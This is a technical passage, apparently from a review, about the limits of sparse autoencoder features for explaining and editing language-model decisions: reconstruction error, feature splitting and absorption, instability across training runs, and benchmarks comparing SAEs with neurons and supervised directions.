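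The effect on existing work depends on the dictionary. Delisle and Tan trained fairly small SAEs on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Among public dictionaries, the ratio of the error outside PC1 to the overall error was only 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, but 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen Scope. Qwen Scope's developers had removed extreme activations before training, and removing them before the evaluation too reduced its ratio to about 1.03.

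Image models can have the same problem. In DINOv2-base, PC1 accounted for 96.2% of the variance in patch activations, and SAEs that missed 1.3% of the total variance missed 34.3% of the variance outside PC1. Adding registers, extra tokens where the model can store such values instead, nearly eliminated the difference between these two percentages.

### Flipping a verb with five features

Delisle and Tan also tested whether the corrected rankings provide better features for counterfactual edits. They used templates to build sentences in which the model has to choose between "is" and "are". They paired each sentence with a donor, in which the subject changed between singular and plural, and a control, in which only another noun changed. From each ranking's top 50 features, they selected the five that did most to change the verb on a separate set of sentences. They then copied those features'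 values from the donor or the control into the original sentence, keeping the reconstruction error. An edit succeeded if copying from the donor flipped the verb and copying from the control did not.

The table gives the success rates, averaged over three training runs. In the last column, the edit is twice the difference between the donor's feature values and the original's:

| Model | Standard ranking | Post-hoc | Bypass | Post-hoc, doubled edit |
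|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% | 49.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% | 78.7% |

In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, the standard ranking produced no successful edits, but both repairs produced some. Gemma-2-2B, whose standard ranking already contained stable features, stayed at 64–65% with or without the repairs. This is good evidence that tiles had crowded out features related to grammatical number.

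However, most edits at the donor's own values still failed in the three models that improved. Editing more features made almost no difference. In Pythia-1.4B, edits to one feature succeeded 31.8% of the time, and edits to five succeeded 31.9% of the time. Doubling the size of the edit helped much more, but it pushes the features past the donor's values, so the result no longer corresponds to a plural subject in the donor sentence. The verb may stay the same because of the original sentence's reconstruction error or because of the thousands of features left unedited, and the success rates aren't enough to separate these explanations.

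In a related experiment, Delisle and Tan applied the edits to the reconstruction and dropped the error. With the post-hoc ranking, the success rates were 34.3% for GPT-2, 67.0% for Pythia-1.4B, 17.4% for Qwen and 77.1% for Gemma-2-2B. The increase may not be due to the missing error, because this experiment also used different test sentences and a different rule for selecting features. The control edit guards against some false flips. If dropping the error were enough to change the verb, the control would usually change it too, and the edit would count as a failure. But if dropping the error only made the model less likely to produce the original verb, adding the donor's features could then change the verb, and the edit would count as a success.

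### Controls to report with an edit

The simplest control is to run the model on the unedited reconstruction and report that score next to the original one. This is useful even if the edit keeps the reconstruction error, because the difference between the two scores measures how much the decision depends on information that no feature represents. In the small example, the difference is 0.5 of the original 2.3 points.

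With a donor, one should also measure the error-only effect by copying the donor's error and leaving the features alone. In the table at the start of this section, the donor's score is 3.0 points below the original's. Copying the features accounts for 2.0 points and copying the error for the other 1.0, so an explanation that mentions only the features leaves out a third of the difference. In a real model, the two effects may not add up to the total because later layers are nonlinear, so it helps to copy the donor's whole activation as well. Delisle and Tan included this control, along with copying only PC1 and copying everything except PC1.

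The remaining control is a random edit of the same length, at the same layer and tokens. An edit's length alone is a poor guide to its effect. In Guo and colleagues' Turkey example, removing the top-ranked feature moved the activation four times as far as removing the 23rd-ranked one, yet had less effect on the answer. Random edits show how often an edit of that length flips the decision regardless of its direction. In the small example, removing feature 1 moves the activation by 2 units and doesn't flip the answer, but about 17% of random edits of that length do.

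That percentage is high because the example has only three dimensions. In a real activation, most random directions are nearly perpendicular to whatever determines the answer, so a feature edit can beat them without being specific to its label. A harder test, suggested by the follow-up to Gurnee's experiment, is to use differences between pairs of real activations, scaled to the length of the edit. Delisle and Tan's random comparison selected five features from random sets of 50 and had a success rate of 0% in every model, but the random edits weren't matched in size to the edits they were compared with. The original and the donor differ in only one word, so many randomly chosen features probably have the same value in both, and copying them changes nothing.

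## Splitting, absorption and unstable features

Even a dictionary with no reconstruction error could give misleading edits. Many sets of directions can rebuild the same activations from a few features at a time. The set an SAE learns depends on its dictionary size, sparsity setting and random starting point. If two equally accurate dictionaries divide an activation differently, removing one feature from each can have different effects.

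### How many features one change takes

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features on the same one-layer language model. The smallest had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three, and the largest had many more. The paper calls this feature splitting. Of the three base64 features, one responded to letters, one to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The digit feature made another digit less likely as the next token, which is correct because the tokenizer would have merged adjacent digits into one token. The narrower features therefore reflected real differences in what the model predicts.

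Splitting changes what an edit means. Suppose a model completes "In Lyon, people commonly speak" with "French". A small dictionary may have a single "French city" feature, while a larger one has separate features for Paris, Lyon and eighteen other cities. Ablating one feature may change the answer for this sentence in either dictionary, but changing it for all twenty cities takes one feature in the small dictionary and twenty in the large one. Replacing "French city" with "German city" suggests what the model would write if the city were in Germany, whereas replacing "Lyon" with "Munich" also changes all the model's other associations with the two cities.

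Larger dictionaries can merge concepts as well as divide them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary of nine can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one, which is sparser. The table shows how many feature values have to change in each dictionary. The last column gives the length of the edit to the activation, assuming the colour and shape directions have length 1 and are at right angles.

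| Edit | Six features | Nine features | Length of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square to red square | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Blue square to red circle | 4 | 2 | 2.00 |

With nine features, changing the colour alone takes as many feature changes as changing both colour and shape, so a search for the fewest changes would treat the two edits as equally small. The two edits still differ in length, and each has the same length in both dictionaries, so length is the better measure for comparing explanations from dictionaries of different sizes.

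### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only divide up what smaller ones already contain. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and inserted features from one SAE into a smaller one. If an inserted feature improved the reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it made the reconstruction worse, it mostly duplicated existing features, and the researchers could swap it in for those features instead of adding it.

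Both kinds were common. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no close counterpart in the smallest dictionary, which had 768 features. A search in the smallest dictionary could never produce an edit to that feature, even if the model's decision depended on the phrase.

Leask and colleagues tested whether features in large dictionaries are combinations of other features by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 directions. It broke an "Albert Einstein" feature into components for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The components resembled features from a small SAE trained directly on the model's activations.

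If ablating the Einstein feature changes an answer, the answer may depend only on Einstein being German, or only on his being a scientist. Editing the components separately could show which. However, the breakdown is incomplete, because the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete set of basic units, and suggest trying several sizes for each task.

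### A silent feature whose concept is present

Splitting is fairly harmless if the narrower features are easy to find. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a more serious problem called feature absorption. A general feature can fail to activate on an input that clearly contains its concept, because a more specific feature already represents that concept.

"A is for Absorption" studied feature absorption by asking models for the first letter of a word, using prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T". In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one SAE feature seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S but silent on "short", although the model could spell the word. A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its decoder direction had a component along the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as large as the general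 feature's, but its activation was about five times as high, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer for this word. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, ablating what remained had no significant effect. The feature therefore affected the answer because it carried information about the first letter.

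A small example shows why training produces absorption. Let p = (1, 0) be the direction for "starts with S" and c = (0, 1) the direction for whatever else distinguishes "short". The activation on "short" is p + c = (1, 1). A dictionary with the directions p and c needs two active features, each with the value 1. If the second feature points along (1, 1)/√2 instead, it can reconstruct the activation by itself with a value of √2. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second dictionary uses one active feature instead of two, and its feature values sum to 1.41 instead of 2. Any input that has the specific concept also has the general one, so the combined feature can represent both concepts on all of these inputs.

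Now suppose the model answers "S" when the first coordinate is above 0.5. With the absorbing dictionary, the possible edits are:

| Edit on "short" | Activation | Answer "S"? |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | yes |
| Set "starts with S" to 0 | (1, 1) | yes |
| Set "short" to 0 | (0, 0) | no |
| Set "starts with S" to −1 | (0, 1) | no |

Setting the general feature to zero changes nothing because it is already zero, so one might wrongly conclude that the answer does not depend on the first letter. Ablating the "short" feature flips the answer but also removes the word. The last edit is the only one that removes only the first letter, but it requires a negative value, which the encoder never produces.

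Patching can fail for the same reason. Suppose a dictionary's feature for the word "keys" has absorbed grammatical number. The "plural subject" feature would then be zero on both "The key to the cabinets" and its donor, "The keys to the cabinets". Copying its value would do nothing, and the gradient estimate of its effect would also be zero.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and a single other feature dominates. It also relies on ablation, which has little effect in late layers, where the model has already moved the spelling information to another token. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, avoids this limit by measuring how much of the concept's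 direction each feature contributes. *HiPACE* (2026), which studied families of related concepts in Pythia-160m, reports that edits along the general direction and along the specific ones had comparable effects, so the effect belonged to the family's subspace rather than to one general feature.

### Another random start, another explanation

Even with the same data, size and sparsity, two training runs can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too. By this measure, 30% of features were shared in a dictionary of about 131,000 trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, and 42% in a dictionary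 of about 33,000 for Pythia-160M.

Comparing more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its activity could be predicted well from its description. A clear label is therefore not evidence that another run would find the same feature.

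A matched feature may not give the same edit either. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, so equal steps along them end 0.77 steps away from each other. Suppose part of an activation is (2, 2), and the model answers "yes" if the second number is above 1. Run A learns the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and run B learns (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Both reconstruct the activation perfectly:

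| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature values | 2 and 2 | 2.8 and 0.4 |
| After removing feature 1 | (0, 2), "yes" | (−0.24, 0.32), "no" |
| After removing both features | (0, 0), "no" | (0, 0), "no" |

Feature 1 in run A and feature 1 in run B have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so they count as a match. But removing feature 1 flips the answer only in run B. The two pairs of directions span the same plane, so removing everything in that plane gives the same result for both runs.

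In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the disagreement between real dictionaries is of this kind. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. This overlap is higher than Paulo and Belrose found, probably in part because the dictionaries were smaller and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

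The unstable features mattered less on average. Removing four times as many of them as stable ones, to make up for their lower activity, still damaged the model's predictions much less. The unstable features also tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. This is reassuring about a model's general behaviour, but a rare feature can still determine a particular answer. There were also exceptions, such as the tiles described in the previous section, which were among the most important features in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 dictionaries but rarely recurred.

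Individual unstable features rarely reappeared across runs, but together they spanned nearly the same subspace each time. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true directions lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 directions in nearly every run, while those in the plane had a reappearance rate of about 25%.

This is good evidence that the disagreement isn't just noise. It is less useful for choosing an edit, because GPT-2's unstable features share a subspace with an effective dimension of about 60% of the activation's 768 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of any difference between two inputs. To explain a decision about grammatical number, we need a much smaller subspace that recurs and relates specifically to number.

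### Do general features return in larger dictionaries?

Another possibility is that splitting and absorption are problems of medium-sized dictionaries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that every activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed set, called atoms. It proves that, if the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any smaller dictionary that describes every activation exactly must use at least twice as many features on some input. It also proves that dictionaries trained with suitable sparsity recover the most common atoms first, and recover more atoms as the dictionary grows.

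The theory offers an explanation for splitting. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat", and every dog or cat is also a pet. If the dictionary has room for only one feature, the best choice is mostly "pet", with a little "dog" and "cat" mixed in. If it has room for two, it does better to learn "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no feature is active on all pets. If it has room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately, and the general feature returns.

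Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger one. The best general feature for text beginning with "a" was active on 96% of examples beginning with "ab" in the 512-feature dictionary, 24% in the 2,048-feature dictionary and 95% in the 131,072-feature dictionary. Separate features for "ab" and other two-letter beginnings existed alongside it.

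The dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features per text as the largest ones. This suggests that limiting active features too tightly causes much of the splitting. Peng and colleagues predict that Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet have this problem, which would explain why the directions for San Francisco landmarks lie so close together.

It is unclear whether these results apply to activations inside language models. An embedding summarises a finished text, whereas a language model's activations exist at every token and layer and include intermediate results that later layers use. Peng and colleagues leave tests on the residual stream to future work.

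The evidence from language models is mixed. Many features recur across runs in GPT-2, but Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in Gemma dictionaries with 65,000 features than in those with 16,000, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between runs as dictionaries grew. These dictionaries may still be in the dip that the theory predicts. But this defence makes the theory hard to refute, because one can always call a dictionary that fails too small or too sparse.

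In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that allowing more active features, by raising k from 32 to 80, increased the share of unstable features from 5.3% to 11.8%. Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend in Pythia. A setting that reduces absorption may therefore make individual features less reproducible.

Even a dictionary that recovers both general and specific features may not determine what an edit does. For hierarchical features, Peng and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that each feature is active on the right inputs. Suppose "pet" contributes a to the activation and "dog" contributes b. In another valid dictionary, "pet" could contribute 2a on dogs and "dog" could contribute b − a. The sum is the same and both features are active on the same inputs, so they can keep the same labels. But the counterfactuals differ, because setting "dog" to zero leaves a with the first dictionary and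 2a with the second.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs try to keep general features by changing the training loss. Their name comes from Russian nesting dolls. The first few features have to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary:

L = Σ_{m in M} ‖h − ĥ_m‖² + λ S(z)

Here ĥ_m is the reconstruction from the first m features, and M is the list of group sizes.

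In the "short" example, let the first group contain only "starts with S" and the second contain both features. If "short" absorbs the first letter, the first group reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2, while the full dictionary has an error of 0. If the features stay separate, the first group's error is 1 and the full dictionary's is still 0. Absorption now raises the total error from 1 to 2, so training favours keeping "starts with S" active unless the sparsity penalty is large.

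Experiments on language models and artificial data support this remedy. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained nested dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B and found less absorption than in ordinary SAEs (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*). *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports that, in earlier experiments on artificial trees of concepts, ordinary SAEs absorbed the general concepts and nested dictionaries reduced the problem. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related design that nests the number of active features instead of the dictionary. It cut the share of unstable features from 9.8% to 2.8%, while the variance explained fell from 89.2% to 87.6%.

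Nesting probably introduces another problem, because a small first group has too few features to represent every concept separately. When a family of concepts has only one feature, the best direction for that feature mixes the general concept with its common special cases, as in the pet example. Raising the first group's "pet" feature might therefore also make the activation slightly more like one for a dog or a cat.

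### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts can't be represented along a single direction, however large the dictionary is. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a multi-dimensional representation irreducible if no change of coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. They grouped SAE features with similar decoder directions and examined the activations each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the reconstructions from one group formed a circle with the days of the week in order. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use such circles for calculations with days.

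Editing one feature moves an activation along a straight line, not around a circle. Suppose the seven days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). Adding one unit of Tuesday's direction to Monday gives (1.62, 0.78), which is 1.80 from the centre and halfway between the two days in angle. Reaching Tuesday requires removing Monday and adding Tuesday in the same edit.

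Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements for age, temperature, colours and years in Llama-3.1-8B. In all five types of SAE they trained, including Matryoshka SAEs, each curve was spread over many overlapping features, rather than spanned by a small fixed group, as would be ideal. Most of these features covered only part of the curve. Among the features for years, some represented the last digit and were active once every ten years, while others represented the decade. Changing 1987 to 1992 would take coordinated changes to both kinds.

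A valid edit may also have to stop at particular points on the curve. Engels and colleagues suggested that the circle of days represents continuous time, and Bhalla and colleagues found that moving between days changed the model's predictions smoothly. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found instead that the days in three language models behave like seven separate states. When the researchers moved an activation in an early layer around the circle at a constant speed, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. The output changed more smoothly when they moved an activation in a layer near the output, so the choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement.

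Gupta and colleagues also tested whether points between days represent times of day. Mentioning an early or late hour moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as mentioning the hour did. Steering along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, while steering the same distance in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday therefore seems to represent neither a time nor a real day, and a flip found there would be hard to describe as a change to the input.

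### Editing a feature, a group or a subspace

A single feature is a reasonable choice for explaining a decision on one input, if the feature is active on that input. Its label should also remain accurate in a second dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting how stable features are across random starts alongside the reconstruction loss. A more direct test for an edit is to find the closest feature in another training run, repeat the edit there, and report whether the decision still flips.

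If absorption has silenced a general feature, its decoder direction may still be useful. Instead of setting the feature's value, one can set the activation's projection on that direction:

h′ = h + (t − h · d) d

where d is the decoder direction and t is the desired projection. In the "short" example, t = 0 gives (0, 1), which removes the first letter and keeps the rest. In a real model, the projection also picks up signals from overlapping directions, so one should choose t from inputs that differ mainly in the concept under study.

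A claim about a whole class, such as all French cities, is better tested with a group of features that includes the general feature and the narrower ones that carry the same concept. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found such groups within single dictionaries. For colours, days and temperature, Bhalla and colleagues recovered the groups more clearly from which features are active together or exclude one another than from similar decoder directions. They warn that this method is still unreliable, because many features respond to more than one thing. The group should therefore be fixed before testing whether editing it flips the decision. Otherwise, the search can keep adding features until the decision flips.

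When a concept has several dimensions, or runs disagree about individual features, one can copy the donor's whole position in a subspace:

h′ = h + P(h_donor − h)

P projects onto the space spanned by a group's decoder directions. Two training runs whose groups span the same space give the same edit, even if they divide that space into different features. The edit also includes any part of the reconstruction error that lies in the space. For days of the week, copying the values from a real Tuesday example avoids landing on meaningless points between days. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) builds this idea into training by learning a dictionary of subspaces instead of single directions.

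A subspace edit gives a less specific explanation because it changes everything that differs between the two inputs within that space, much as SCALE's prototypes change many tissue properties at once. With enough dimensions, it is almost the same as copying the donor's whole activation, which would flip most decisions without explaining them. A report of the result should therefore include the number of dimensions and the flip rate for random subspaces of the same size.

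## Tests of separability and comparison with other bases

Researchers can test directly whether a dictionary's features are disentangled by editing one concept and measuring the effect on the others. Accurate reconstruction doesn't show this. In most such tests, SAE features have done worse than directions learned from labelled examples, and in some they have done no better than single neurons. The results also depend heavily on how researchers choose the features, and an analyst looking for an unexpected cause has no labels to guide that choice.

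### What sparsity can guarantee

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proved that learning disentangled coordinates from unlabelled data requires assumptions about both the model and the data. For any set of independent factors, infinitely many other codes mix the factors and still produce the same data distribution.

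For example, suppose images vary in brightness z1 and size z2, which are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero. The mixtures (z1 + z2)/√2 and (z1 − z2)/√2 are also independent and follow the same curve. A decoder built for the mixtures can generate exactly the same images, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which pair is right. But changing either mixture alone changes both brightness and size. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, none of them SAEs, and found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled ones without labels.

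An assumption of sparsity can help choose between a code that gives each concept its own coordinate and one that mixes the concepts across coordinates. Suppose two concepts each appear in 10% of inputs, independently of each other. The separate code has 0.2 nonzero entries per input on average. In the mixed code, both entries are nonzero whenever either concept is present, which happens on 19% of inputs, so the average is 0.38. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the separate code.

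Sparsity can separate concepts only if they often occur apart. If they always appear together, with strengths that vary independently, both codes have two nonzero entries on the same inputs, so counting entries gives no reason to prefer either. For example, every city in France is also in Europe, so sparsity does little to help separate a city's country from its continent. A sparsity penalty also doesn't depend on which concepts affect the model's output.

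### Assuming that behaviour changes sparsely

In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues start from the output instead. They assume that changing a model's behaviour requires changing only a few concepts, however many the input contains.

In their example, a language model estimates the probability that the person described in a short biography earns a six-figure salary. The probability is high for lawyers and low for painters, regardless of gender. For middle-income occupations such as accounting, it is higher for men than for women. The outputs fall into four ranges, which serve as behaviour classes. Moving from the lowest class to the highest requires a change of occupation, while moving between the two middle classes requires only a change of gender.

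The method needs two assumptions. The probability of each class c has to depend on the concepts z through a weighted sum,

P(c | z) ∝ exp(w_c · z)

and each concept has to be the only one that can, by itself, move some inputs between some pair of classes. The method trains an encoder to predict the class from a short code. For each pair of classes, it also requires at least some examples to differ by a change in a single coordinate. Goyal and colleagues prove that, if both assumptions hold, this recovers the true concepts up to their order and scale.

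Goyal and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with known concepts, using a disentanglement score that is 1 when each coordinate captures at most one concept. With two concepts and a complicated nonlinear mixture, an ordinary autoencoder scored 0, an autoencoder that also predicted the class scored 0.02, and their method scored 0.90. All three codes contained full information about the concepts, so the two low-scoring codes had mixed the concepts without losing them. They report that their method also outperformed sparse autoencoders.

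The assumptions are hard to check on a real model, and they fail for some simple decisions. A choice between "is" and "are" has only two classes, so only one concept can satisfy the requirement. The analyst would have to divide the outputs more finely, as the salary example does. The training objective has no term for reconstructing the activation, so a change in the code does not by itself specify an edit to the network.

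### Changing one name and keeping the rest

Tests on a real model work better with a task whose relevant concepts are already known. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* uses indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Earlier research had found that the model relies on which name appears once, which appears twice, and which comes first.

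Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary by averaging activations. The vector for Mary as the answer is

u(Mary) = mean activation when the answer is Mary − mean activation over all prompts

To change the answer from Mary to Mike, the edit adds u(Mike) − u(Mary) to the activation. These edits were made at groups of attention heads that do the same job. An edit counted as accurate if the model then predicted the same word as it did with the activation from a real prompt about Mike.

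For the SAEs, they allowed two changes per edit, usually removing one feature and adding another. Accuracy alone would be misleading here. A dictionary could have one feature for every combination of names and order, and swapping two such features would give the right answer while replacing everything else in the activation. They therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction the removed features had supplied:

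weight of feature k = (z_k d_k) · (ĥ − b_dec) / ‖ĥ − b_dec‖²

The weights of all active features add up to 1. A feature for a whole combination has weight 1, while a feature for one of three equally large, perpendicular parts has weight one third. A good edit is accurate and removes little weight.

Standard SAEs did clearly worse than the supervised vectors. Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, came closer, and TopK SAEs came closer still. The gap was smallest when the program selected the best features for each edit, and larger when it selected features whose activity matched the attribute. An SAE with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values did much worse, so training those directions was useful.

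The conditions favoured the SAEs, because the successful ones were trained on prompts from the task itself and the TopK SAE had exactly three active features, one for each attribute. Standard SAEs trained on general web text did worse. An SAE can therefore separate concepts well when the people training it know how many there are and have suitable data, but people who explain a model with a public dictionary seldom have either advantage.

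### Changing the country and keeping the continent

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) designed RAVEL, a data set of cities, people and other entities, to measure separability more directly. Suppose the original input is about Paris, the donor is about Tokyo, and we want to change only the country. After the edit, the model's output should place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. The cause score is the share of edits that give the target attribute its donor value. The isolation score is the share of questions about other attributes whose answers stay the same, and the overall score is the average of the two. Copying nothing would ideally score 0 on cause and 1 on isolation, and copying the whole activation would score 1 and 0, so both edits average one half even though neither separates the attributes.

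Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a subspace for such edits by gradient descent, using examples labelled with the answer the edit should produce. It then copies the donor's position in that subspace, as in the subspace edits of the previous section. A version of DAS that trains for both requirements at once gave the best RAVEL results on Llama2-7B.

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, applied this test to four public SAEs. For each SAE, they learned which features to copy to change a city's country but not its continent, or the other way round, and they did the same with individual neurons. The SAEs struggled to match the neurons, and none came close to DAS.

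The MIB benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each task has a simple causal model with intermediate variables, such as whether an addition carries a one. To change one variable, a method selects part of an activation to copy from a donor. Its score is how often the language model then gives the answer that the causal model predicts when only that variable changes. Copying a part that also encodes other variables tends to produce a different answer, so the score reflects both the intended change and its side effects. DAS again did best, and SAE features were no better than neurons.

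DAS has an advantage because it trains on labelled examples of the edit that the test measures. The comparison with neurons is stronger evidence against SAEs, because neither basis had labels until the selection step. Neurons do have one advantage over SAEs, since they leave no reconstruction error.

A high score for DAS also doesn't guarantee that the model normally uses the subspace. Suppose the first number in an activation differs between countries but has no effect on the answer, while the second affects the answer but is zero on every real input. If the original is (1, 0), the donor is (−1, 0) and DAS learns the direction (1, 1)/√2, then copying the donor's position along that direction adds (−1, −1) and gives (0, −1). The second number now changes the answer, although it plays no part in the model's ordinary behaviour. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described such cases in *Is This the Subspace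 You Are Looking for?* (2023). Hewitt's vector with four unrelated effects is a similar reason to be cautious about directions found by gradient descent.

RAVEL's target is also a problem for counterfactual explanations, because an edit that succeeds in changing a city's country to Japan while keeping its continent as Europe represents an impossible case. If a model computes the continent from the country, changing the country should also change the continent, which counts as a failure in RAVEL. Makelov and colleagues raise a related concern that concepts which make sense to people may not match the variables a model computes. A low isolation score can therefore mean either that the features are entangled or that the model's variables depend on one another.

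### An audit with known directions

Researchers know which variables a network uses if they have built them in. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a small network to store 32 artificial properties in eight dimensions. The network represented 22 of them well and dropped the rest. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 features on the network's activations and matched each property to the feature with the closest decoder direction, counting a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 as a recovery.

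For the ablation test, Bal presented a property on its own, set the matched feature to zero, and calculated

specificity = drop in the property's output / average absolute change in the other outputs

For the steering test, Bal raised the feature on inputs without the property and measured the effect the same way. A specificity of 1 would mean the edit changed its target no more than it changed anything else.

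| | TopK, k = 4 | TopK, k = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Properties recovered, of 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Recovered, but feature never active | 2 | 3 |
| Median specificity of ablation | 133.8 | 68.3 |
| Median specificity of steering | 37.7 | 16.9 |

Most edits were therefore very precise, especially with the better SAE. Bal reports in the abstract that up to 77% of recovered features in the worse SAE are "causally inert". That figure comes from an earlier run and counts all 22 closest matches, most of which were below the 0.90 threshold.

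For each of the features that never became active, the network had stored two properties in opposite directions along the same line. The SAE learned one feature for the line, and because its encoder allows no negative values, the feature was active for only one of the two properties. Ablating it on an input with the other property did nothing, but setting it to a negative value produced that other property with a specificity of up to 310. A search that keeps feature values within their observed range would miss this edit, just as it misses edits hidden by absorption.

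Bal's results on GPT-2 small were much weaker. Bal wrote prompts for 83 concepts, estimated a direction for each from eight prompts with the concept and eight without, and lowered the threshold for a match to 0.5. Only seven concepts had a matching feature, and one of those features was never active. The median specificity of ablation was 1.63, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 5.34, so the edits were barely specific to their targets. One feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The weak results may be partly due to estimating each direction from so few prompts, which is unreliable. Bal did not test neurons or learned subspaces for comparison.

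### AxBench and a reply

AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measures something less demanding, which is whether a method can make a model bring a given concept into its answers. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. Prompting the model to mention the concept worked best, followed by finetuning. SAE features did far worse, and even adding the difference between average activations with and without the concept worked better than they did.

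Jørgensen and Hansen replied in May 2026 that poor labels and settings had caused much of this failure. AxBench's labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website with descriptions of SAE features written by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. They labelled a feature "baseball", for example, if it was active on a large share of the words in posts tagged "baseball" and on few words elsewhere. They ignored rare tags, removed features with little direct effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches from each site.

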